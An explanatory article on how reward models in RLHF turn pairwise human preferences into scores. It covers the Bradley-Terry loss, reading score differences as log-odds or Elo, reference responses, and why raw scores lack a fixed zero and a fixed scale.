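# Scoring responses against a reference with a reward model: what the score differences mean and how to compare policies with them

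## What is a reward model, and where does its score come from?

A reward model is a language model modified to output a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and one response, and the number estimates how much people would like that response compared with other responses to the same prompt. Before any transformation, the number is called the raw score, or logit, and has no upper or lower limit. The language model whose responses the reward model scores is called the policy.

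Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards what people prefer. Developers first fine-tune a model on human-written examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then collect human comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the policy by trial and error to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method at OpenAI to one narrow task, writing short summaries ("TL;DRs") of Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) later openly reproduced that work and documented details that most papers leave out, so the summarisation task is a good example of where a score comes from.

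### The data: one prompt, two responses, one label

Annotators in the summarisation project saw a Reddit post and two summaries of it, and picked the better one. Each record in the released dataset holds the post, the two summaries, the names of the models or people that produced them, the annotator's choice and sometimes the annotator's confidence. Reward-model training normally uses only the post, the two summaries and the choice. Those fields don't record how good either summary is, or how much better the chosen one is.

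The label is also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. On a subset of the comparisons, the annotators still agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A model that output only a winner for each pair would fit such data badly, which is one reason to have it predict a probability instead.

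### Turning a language model into a scorer

At every position in a text, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state. A final layer, the unembedding, converts that vector into one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and those logits determine which token is likely to come next. To build a reward model, developers take off this last layer and put a much smaller one in its place, a linear layer with a single output:

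score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) did this to LLaMA-30B, an open language model from Meta, in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. The layers below start with the language model's weights, so the scorer starts with what that model had learned about text. Huang and colleagues, like the OpenAI team before them, start from the SFT model rather than the pretrained one.

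The new layer starts out random, so the score means nothing before training. Even its sign is arbitrary. Clymer and colleagues point out that swapping the "good" and "bad" labels in the training data would give a model with the opposite preferences. Any meaning the score has comes from the comparisons and the loss function that connects it to them.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

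That connection is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each item i a positive strength p(i), and the chance that a judge prefers i to j is i's share of the total:

P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual fix, which is to write each strength as an exponential, p(i) = exp(r(i)). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(i)) then gives

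P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For language models, the items are two responses to the same prompt and r is the reward model's raw score. Clymer and colleagues describe the procedure in just these terms: obtain a logit for each response, subtract, apply the sigmoid. The formulation is still current, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives it as the common way to model pairwise preferences.

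The training loss follows by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the weights under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable. Take a dataset of prompts x, each with a chosen response c and a rejected response d. The model gives the label on one such pair the probability σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)). If the labels are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Averaged over the pairs, the result is

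loss = average of −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d))

Some papers write the term for each pair as log(1 + exp(r(x, d) − r(x, c))), which is the same thing.

If the two scores are equal, the loss on that pair is log 2, about 0.69. If the chosen response is ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss matters more than its value because the slope determines how the weights change. The size of the slope equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, which is 0.12 when the chosen response is ahead by 2 and 0.88 when it is behind by 2. Pairs that the model currently gets wrong therefore account for most of the change in the weights, and pairs it already separates well have little effect.

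The loss depends only on the chosen score minus the rejected one, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the fit to the data equally good. This free constant is the prompt offset. The simplest case is the constant b in the linear layer, which cancels in every comparison, so the comparisons don't determine its value.

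When a reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, its score has no meaningful zero, because annotators only say which of two responses is better. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a reward model trained on single responses that annotators have marked good or bad. That model's score estimates the log-odds that a response is good, so a score of zero means even odds.

Developers have varied the recipe in ways that affect how to read the scores. For Llama 2, Meta used annotators' grades as well as their choices. By Lambert's account, the loss subtracted an extra term from the score difference, and this term was larger when the annotator saw a larger gap in quality. In his example, the term is 3 when a response graded 5 is compared with one graded 2. A model trained this way learns to score clearly unequal responses further apart, so the sigmoid of its score difference is no longer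 the probability it was trained to predict. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after the gains from it shrank. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead changed the data by having annotators rank between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Those pairs are far from independent, although the derivation assumes they are, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training batch and averaging their losses.

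### Reading the score at the end token

A linear layer on top of a language model can produce a number at every token, but the score is the number at the last one. These language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a given position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last position depends on the whole response. Developers therefore mark the end of each response with a special end-of-text token and take the number at that position as the score. The training loss uses only that number.

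Huang and colleagues list the values that a reward model with a billion parameters gives to the tokens of one short summary. The first few tokens get −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85. The last word gets −1.83, the question mark after it 0.24, and the end token 0.65, which is the summary's score. Nothing in training tied the earlier values to anyone's judgement, so their rise doesn't mean that the summary starts badly and improves. Huang and colleagues found that values at tokens other than the end token were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they looked at.

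A response without an end token therefore has no defined score. This happens whenever a policy reaches its length limit mid-sentence. The software usually returns a number anyway, taken from the last token. In the same paper, a rambling response from the base model, before any fine-tuning, breaks off mid-sentence and has a listed score of −6.72. The response is plainly bad, but the number comes from a position that the loss never trained. For reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues replace such scores with a fixed −1, and they suspect that the OpenAI team did the same. The fixed score also pushes the policy to finish within the limit.

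Padding can cause a related error. Software adds padding tokens to the shorter responses in a batch to make them all the same length, and Huang and colleagues find the end token by taking the token just before the first padding token. Many projects use the same token for padding and for the end of the text. In those projects, this method would select the token before the end token, and the summary above would score 0.24 instead of 0.65. Anyone comparing scores from two codebases should first check how each one finds the end token.

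### What to compare a response with

Only differences between scores are informative, so a response's raw score has to be compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. When that other response serves as a fixed standard of comparison, it is called the reference response, or in some papers an anchor or a baseline. Researchers get reference responses from several sources, and the choice of source determines what "better than the reference" means.

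In the summarisation work, the reference is the summary written by the post's author. One post in the reproduction comes from a 22-year-old who has fallen for a friend while living with a girlfriend. The largest reward model scored the author's summary −1.66, a summary from the SFT model −3.42 and one from the policy after reinforcement learning 2.87. The difference from the reference is therefore −1.76 for the SFT summary and +4.53 for the policy's. Both teams also shifted all scores by one constant so that the human summaries average zero, and Huang and colleagues store the shift in b, which training had not determined. Individual human summaries can still score above or below zero, as this one did at −1.66 and another post's in the same paper did at 1.34.

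Human answers are expensive, and many prompts have none, so a sample from a frozen model can serve as a cheaper reference. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) describes drawing several responses per prompt from the SFT model before reinforcement learning begins, and scoring them with the same reward model that will score the policy. *RRC* (2026) also takes its reference responses from a fixed model, but its reward model judges the policy's response and the reference together instead of scoring each one alone. *RRC* uses a fixed model because the quality of references drawn from the policy in training would change as the policy changed, which would shift the standard used to measure it.

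For some properties, a stock sentence can serve as the reference. To train a model to be harmless, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". They reasoned that a refusal is harmless enough, so any response preferred to it for harmlessness is acceptable. The same sentence would be useless as a reference for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer is more helpful.

For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the SFT model, scored them, and used the 85th percentile score as the reference. In practice, they estimated this percentile by training two small predictors for the mean and spread of scores on each prompt and assuming the scores follow a bell curve. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they used a lower percentile, in some runs the median. A percentile is steadier than the score of a single sample, which may be unusually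 good or bad. But it has no text attached, so annotators can't compare it with the candidate to check whether people prefer the candidate.

### The reference policy is something else

The word "reference" has a second use in this field. During reinforcement learning, developers hold the policy close to a frozen model, usually the one from the previous training stage, and that model is the reference policy. They do it by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

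R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to response y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the frozen model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which gives the KL penalty its name. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

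The reference policy enters this formula only through its probabilities, so it doesn't have to generate responses for the reward model to score. A reference response contributes its raw score. In the summarisation work, a human wrote the reference response, and the reference policy is the SFT model. Wang and colleagues use one SFT model for both jobs, measuring the penalty from it and sampling from it to set the quantile. This is probably why reference policies and reference responses get confused, but either can be changed without changing the other.

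A reward model can also improve responses without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues tried values of N up to 191. This method needs no reference response, because subtracting the reference's score from all N scores wouldn't change which response scores highest.

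## What does the difference between two scores mean?

To compare a candidate response with a reference, researchers score both on the same prompt with the same reward model. The candidate's score minus the reference's is the score difference, or margin. Applying the sigmoid to the margin gives the implied preference probability, the chance that an annotator would prefer the candidate.

| Score difference | Odds in favour of the candidate | Implied preference probability |
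| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

A negative difference gives the complement, so −2 means 0.12. The odds follow from another way of writing the Bradley-Terry model, which Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set out as

log [p / (1 − p)] = r(x, candidate) − r(x, reference)

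where p is the implied preference probability. The score difference is therefore a log-odds, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The probability moves much less evenly. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, and going from 4 to 5 adds about one.

Log-odds also add up along a chain of comparisons. If response A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C, and the model must predict that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. But people's choices can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different qualities decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. A model that gives each response a single score can't reproduce such a circle.

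### A worked example

The reproduction by Huang and colleagues includes summaries of the post about the 22-year-old who has fallen for a friend, written by four models and by the post's author. One model was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Another was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. These policies have a billion parameters, and a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters scored all the summaries.

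| Summary | Raw score | Difference from reference | Implied preference probability | End token printed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post's author (reference) | −1.6587 | | | yes |
| SFT model | −3.4151 | −1.76 | 0.15 | yes |
| PPO model | 2.8743 | +4.53 | 0.99 | yes |
| DPO model | 1.354 | +3.01 | 0.95 | no |
| Base model | −6.7223 | −5.06 | 0.006 | no |

For the SFT summary, the predicted probability of being preferred to the author's is 1 / (1 + e^1.76), or about 0.15. If the reward model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often people choose each response, annotators would pick the SFT summary over the author's about 15 times in 100 and the PPO summary over the author's about 99 times in 100. The reference score cancels when the two models' summaries are compared with each other, so PPO's lead over SFT is 4.53 + 1.76 = 6.29, the same as the gap between their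 raw scores.

The base model's 0.006 isn't a prediction about anyone's choices, because its summary has no end token and so no defined score.

For the DPO row, it is less clear whether the model produced an end token. The summary ends with a complete question and has, by a rough count, a little over 40 tokens, while the sampling limit was 53. A model that stops short of the limit has normally produced an end token, and the same model's summaries of three other posts do show one. The token is probably just missing from the printed table, in which case the score of 0.95 can stand. Anyone relying on it should rescore the text with the token in place. A larger DPO model's summary of the same post starts repeating itself and stops mid-sentence, so its listed score of −2.97 means no more than the base model's.

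PPO's large lead is also specific to this post. On another post, about a mother who woke her child with a loud television, the same PPO model's summary scored 1.3313 and the author's scored 1.3359. That difference of −0.005 means the two summaries are about equally likely to be preferred under the reward model.

### Converting to Elo

Elo ratings, which began in chess and now rank chatbots, use the same curve with a different unit. A player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has a predicted chance of winning of

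P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Setting this equal to the sigmoid of a score difference d gives 10^(D/400) = e^d. Taking logarithms,

D = 400 d / ln 10 ≈ 174 d

One unit of score difference is therefore worth about 174 Elo points. PPO's lead over the reference in the example comes to 787 points, and the SFT model's deficit to 305. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the same factor of 174. (Their formula for the win fraction lacks the minus sign, so it works only if the rating difference means the opponent's rating minus one's own.)

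Bai and colleagues at Anthropic add that win fractions, Elo scores and reward-model scores are conceptually interchangeable. They used Elo scores for crowdworkers' choices and raw scores for the reward model's predictions, to avoid confusing the two. The conversion is algebraically correct, but applying it to data assumes that the reward model is calibrated and that the people whose choices are being predicted choose as its annotators did. If all of a reward model's score differences were twice as large as they should be, every Elo gap computed from them would be too.

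An Elo rating usually describes a whole model, but a score difference compares two responses to one prompt, so converting an average difference to Elo is safe only if the differences are similar on every prompt. Suppose a policy scores 4 higher than the reference on half the prompts and 2 lower on the other half. Its average difference is +1, which converts to 174 Elo points and a 73% win rate. But the implied win probabilities on the two halves are 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55, and a 55% win rate corresponds to only about 35 Elo points.

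A chatbot's leaderboard rating also rests on more direct evidence than a reward model's score for a response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With that many comparisons, a rating is close to a direct measurement. In reward-model training, each response typically appears in one comparison, and the responses that researchers later want to score appear in none. The reward model extrapolates their scores from other texts, even when the scores are reported in Elo points.

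### A probability of what?

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B in 70% of comparisons. Everyone might find the choice hard, with each person picking A seven times in ten. Or 70% of people might firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. Or everyone might prefer A, and 30% of the labels are wrong. A reward model that fits the data perfectly learns the same score difference in all three cases, log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The difference between the cases matters when deciding whether to give users A. If tastes are split, A is the wrong answer for three users in ten, but if the labels are wrong, A is the right answer for everyone and 0.7 understates how good a choice it is.

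The Bradley-Terry formula is no evidence for one of these readings over another. The usual derivation assumes that an annotator perceives each response's quality with some random error and picks whichever seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, and the chance of picking A is exactly the sigmoid of the difference in quality. Sun and colleagues show that the same formula results if each annotator has a fixed personal bias and would always give the same answer to a given pair. The randomness then comes from which annotator gets the pair. They treat this as the standard interpretation. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, likewise define the preference probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to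 the other.

Using the sigmoid is itself an assumption. If the difference between errors or biases follows a standard bell curve instead, we get the model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and a score difference of 1 means the higher-scoring response is preferred with probability 0.84 instead of 0.73. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the sigmoid to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

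Repeated judgements of the same pair could show whether tastes are split or everyone is unsure, but preference datasets seldom contain them. If tastes are split 70/30, a person will give the same answer when asked again, while two people drawn at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If everyone is unsure, a person will also agree with their own earlier answer only 58% of the time. You can't measure either rate with one judgement per pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports more generally that identifying the different types of annotator in a population takes rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices.

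In studies that collected repeat judgements, people were quite inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs a second time after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68% of cases. If all pairs were equally hard, that rate would fit a person who picks their favoured response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of only 1.4. The sample is tiny, but a much larger analysis also found inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had rated two closely similar prompts and responses at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median annotator did so in more than half of their similar pairs. Some of those differences may have been reasonable, because similar prompts aren't identical.

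If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, a true preference rate p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) in the data. With 30% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference shows up as 0.7, so no score difference should exceed 0.85. The better response still scores higher as long as ε is below one half. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public datasets before training. With 30% flipped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy at picking the chosen response, while the implied probabilities moved towards 0.5. Heavy label error therefore shrinks score differences but usually doesn't change their sign.

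Differences of taste are probably the largest source of disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these disagreements. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%, and formatting and ambiguous prompts were also frequent causes. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, accounted for 14% and 24%.

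How developers prepare the labels also changes what the probability refers to. Many projects collect several judgements per pair and keep only the majority judgement. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of three picks A 65% of the time, and a very large panel nearly always does. A reward model trained on such labels predicts what a panel would decide, so its probabilities overstate how many individuals agree. Zhang and colleagues compared this practice with training on every annotator's label separately. On MultiPref, using all the labels lowered the average implied probability for pairs with strong agreement from 0.79 to 0.67, but the score differences were still about the same for pairs that divided annotators as for pairs they agreed on. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. Their reward model's probabilities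 therefore describe choices between responses that seemed clearly different to the crowdworker who compared them.

### When annotators have different tastes

When people's tastes differ, there may be no single probability that one response is preferred to another. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own noisy choice probability and defines the pooled probability as the average of these. For example, 70% of a population might mildly prefer A, with a personal score difference of +1, while 30% strongly prefer B, with a difference of −4.

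| Quantity | Probability in favour of A |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of a person in the larger group | 0.73 |
| Choice of a person in the smaller group | 0.02 |
| Share of people who lean towards A | 0.70 |
| Share of labels that favour A | 0.52 |
| Sigmoid of the average personal difference (−0.5) | 0.38 |

A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns the probability of 0.52, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.07. A difference that small makes it look as if nobody cares about the pair, although three people in ten care a great deal. Averaging the personal differences would favour B instead of A, but it treats one person's unit of preference as equal to another's, and choices alone can't establish that.

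With three or more responses, the difference between two scores can have the opposite sign from the majority preference between those two responses. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the best fit with one score per response is 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The difference between A and B is −0.31, which implies a 0.42 probability of preferring A, although the true share is 0.60. Without C in the data, the fit would have been exact, with a difference of +0.41. B scores higher than A because everyone prefers B to C, and the fit can reflect that only by raising B's single score, which also raises it relative to A.

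Halpern and colleagues present the general result that, under these ideal conditions, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, the average chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. Like the Borda voting rule, this rewards broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Real reward models have sparse data and share what they learn across prompts, so they won't follow the rule exactly. But more data of the same kind won't remove the problem, because it appears even with unlimited comparisons. It also makes the score difference between two responses depend partly on which other responses the annotators saw.

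Some researchers collect or model more than which response won. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average strength of preference in a mixed population from how long people take to choose, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each of several quality ratings. If people either love or hate a response, the probabilities can then peak at both a high and a low rating, whereas a single score would put the response in the middle.

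### How reliably people prefer it, and how much better it is

Even if all annotators shared the same tastes, a score difference wouldn't measure the size of an improvement. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, make the reason explicit by adding a noise level q(x) that can vary between prompts:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( [quality of A − quality of B] / q(x) )

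Doubling both the quality gap and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we can infer only their ratio from people's choices. The score difference estimates this ratio. A quality gap of 1 with a noise level of 0.25 gives a score difference of 4 and a choice probability of 0.98. A gap of 8 with a noise level of 4 gives a difference of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The second gap is eight times as large but gets half the score difference because people find it harder to judge.

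*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair are identical except for a spelling mistake in one. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. In this example, nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. In practice, the medical pair could easily get the smaller score difference, because anyone can see a spelling mistake but many annotators would miss the medical error.

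Stronger preferences are often more reliable. In the repeat judgements for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants stuck with 74% of the preferences they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". These percentages come from only 46 and 29 pairs respectively, so the gap could be chance, but it would be odd if there were no connection. When responses to the same prompt differ in the same way, such as summaries that leave out more or less of a post, a larger score difference probably means a larger improvement. This inference is much weaker across different prompts or kinds of flaw, because the noise changes as well.

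To measure directly how much better one response is than another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error, and the stated value of the better answer was 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, one a little more formally, and the value was 0.13. The annotators said that stating an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response.

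Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the payments and another on the choices. On pairs held out from training, the first model's squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower. This shows that the payments aren't just noise, but it is weaker evidence about how badly score differences track value, because a model trained on payments has obvious advantages at predicting them, including that its outputs are in the right units. The Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise on each pair and makes no assumption about how quality gaps vary from one pair to another. Whitfill and Slocum are therefore mistaken when they argue that it is wrong because the payments don't follow a logistic distribution across the dataset. The spelling example doesn't depend on either result, because a trivial improvement that everyone notices will produce a large score difference.

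## Why does a raw score mean little on its own?

A reward model's raw score for a response, such as 2.9 or −3.4, doesn't show on its own whether the response is good or bad. The training comparisons don't determine where zero is, and zero can be in a different place on every prompt. The comparisons do contain information about the unit, but in practice the unit depends in large part on how long and with what settings the developers trained the model.

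### The offset is arbitrary on every prompt

Take a reward model r and build another one by adding any function of the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

C(x) might be 5 on one prompt and −40 on the next. For a chosen response c and a rejected response d to the same prompt,

r′(x, c) − r′(x, d) = r(x, c) + C(x) − r(x, d) − C(x) = r(x, c) − r(x, d)

The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on this difference, so r and r′ fit the data equally well, no matter how many comparisons of this kind we collect.

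The prompt offset is also the only freedom of this sort. Suppose r and r′ imply the same probability for every pair of responses to a prompt. The sigmoid never gives one value for two different inputs, so the score differences must match as well. Pick any response y₀ and compare the others with it:

r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀)

The right-hand side doesn't contain y, so the two models differ only by a function of the prompt.

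*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, treats two such reward functions as equivalent and describes the ambiguity as well known. It also shows that the offset has no effect on the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for, which is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x) / β), and the two factors cancel. Best-of-N selection doesn't depend on the offset either. Developers who use reward models only for these purposes can ignore it, but anyone who reads the scores can't.

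Suppose two reward models score a candidate and a reference response to each of two prompts: "What is the capital of Australia?" and "How can I settle a dispute with a neighbour?"

| Model and prompt | Candidate | Reference | Score difference | Implied preference probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1, capital | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Model 1, dispute | −1 | −3 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Model 2, capital | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |
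| Model 2, dispute | 4 | 2 | +2 | 0.88 |

Model 1 gave the candidate a high raw score on the capital prompt and a low one on the dispute prompt, but the candidate scored below the reference on the capital and above it on the dispute. Model 2 subtracts 5 from Model 1's scores on the capital prompt and adds 5 on the dispute prompt, which reverses the order of the candidate's two raw scores. Both models give the same result whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. Preference datasets usually contain only such comparisons, so they can't show which model's raw scores are right.

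According to the documentation for NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, an open reward model from 2024, a higher score means a better response only when both responses answer the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

People often mistakenly apply the sigmoid to a raw score instead of a score difference. The PPO model's summary of the post about the loud television practically tied with the author's, but the sigmoid of its raw score is 0.79, which looks like a comfortable win. As Wang and colleagues point out, any non-linear transformation of the raw score depends on the unknown C(x).

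The offset can even change which response wins on a single prompt if several reward models score the responses together. Researchers sometimes combine models in an ensemble so that one model's error matters less. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the median or minimum score is meaningless if the models have different offsets. In the example below, two of three models prefer response A. The last two columns add 10 to Model 1's scores and subtract 10 from Model 2's.

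| | A | B | A, shifted | B, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −9.5 | −10.5 |
| Model 3 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

B now has the higher median score, although each model still ranks the two responses as it did before. After the shift, Model 3's score is always the middle one, so its ranking alone determines the result. A still has the higher mean, because a shift changes the mean score of both responses by the same amount.

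### The unit depends on the training recipe

Multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change the rankings, but it changes every implied probability except 0.5. A score difference of 1 implies a probability of 0.73. Doubling all the scores raises that probability to 0.88, and halving them lowers it to 0.62.

Unlike the offset, the scale does affect the likelihood, so in principle the data can determine it. Suppose annotators compare A and B many times and choose A with frequency p. The average loss at a score difference of d is

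−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p. If A wins 73% of the comparisons, the best difference is 1. A difference of 2 would fit the labels for A better, but the 27% of labels for B would cost more than that gains. Disagreement in the labels is therefore what stops the difference from growing. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, state the general result: with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores converge to the true ones, once one score has been set to zero to remove the offset.

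But preference datasets usually have one label per pair. With no opposing label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows (from 0.13 at a difference of 2 to 0.0003 at 8), so if the model could set this difference freely, training would increase it without limit.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times and with option 3 once. After the thousand comparisons, the fitted difference between options 1 and 2 is close to its true value of 1. Option 1 wins the single comparison with option 3 with probability 0.73, which makes the fitted difference between them plus infinity. If option 3 wins instead, the difference is minus infinity, and a policy trained on the scores would wrongly choose option 3. For a similar example, they prove that with probability at least 0.09 the fitted model's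 loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount.

A neural network can't set each score difference separately, because all pairs share its weights. Opposite labels on two similar pairs therefore limit how large either difference grows, much as repeated labels on one pair would. But a large network can memorise individual labels if it trains for long enough. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's observation that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after a single pass through the data. Many developers therefore stop after one pass, as Huang and colleagues did. The size of the score differences at that point depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and any regularisation (extra loss terms that discourage extreme solutions).

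Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked at where in the network the growth happens. Since the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state h, the score difference is

d = ‖w‖ × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖ × cos ψ

where the bars denote the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between w and the difference of the hidden states. In their Llama and Qwen reward models, ‖w‖ started near 1 and stayed there. The distance between the hidden states kept growing over training, and so did its variance from pair to pair.

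That distance also affects how much the model learns from each pair. The size of the update to w is the probability given to the wrong answer multiplied by the distance between the hidden states. If the model has a pair the wrong way round by 2 and the hidden states are 0.5 apart, the update has size 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. If another pair is already right by 2 but its hidden states are 5 apart, its update is larger, at 0.12 × 5 = 0.60. Mistakes therefore dominate training only when the distances are similar. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) argues that this weakens learning from fine distinctions, since responses that differ only slightly tend to have similar hidden states. Its proposed loss, NormBT, adjusts each pair's weight for this distance. A one-point difference in score may therefore not mean the same thing even within one model, because differences between near-identical responses may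 be too small compared with differences between very dissimilar ones.

### How much scores vary between training runs

Huang and colleagues trained each size of reward model four times, each with a different random seed, which changes things like the starting weights of the final layer. They report the mean and spread of the scores on the validation data, and the share of pairs in which the model scored the chosen summary higher. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the four seeds.

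| Parameters | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2.114 ± 0.939 | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 0.628 ± 0.002 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.925 ± 2.386 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 0.669 ± 0.003 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.783 ± 1.545 | 1.912 ± 0.078 | 0.689 ± 0.004 |

For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the mean score varied more between seeds (2.4) than individual scores varied within a run (1.4). The highest and lowest scores varied between seeds by about as much as the mean, as you'd expect if all the scores shifted together. Accuracy hardly changed between seeds. These scores presumably predate the team's final centring step, which would have removed most of the variation in the mean.

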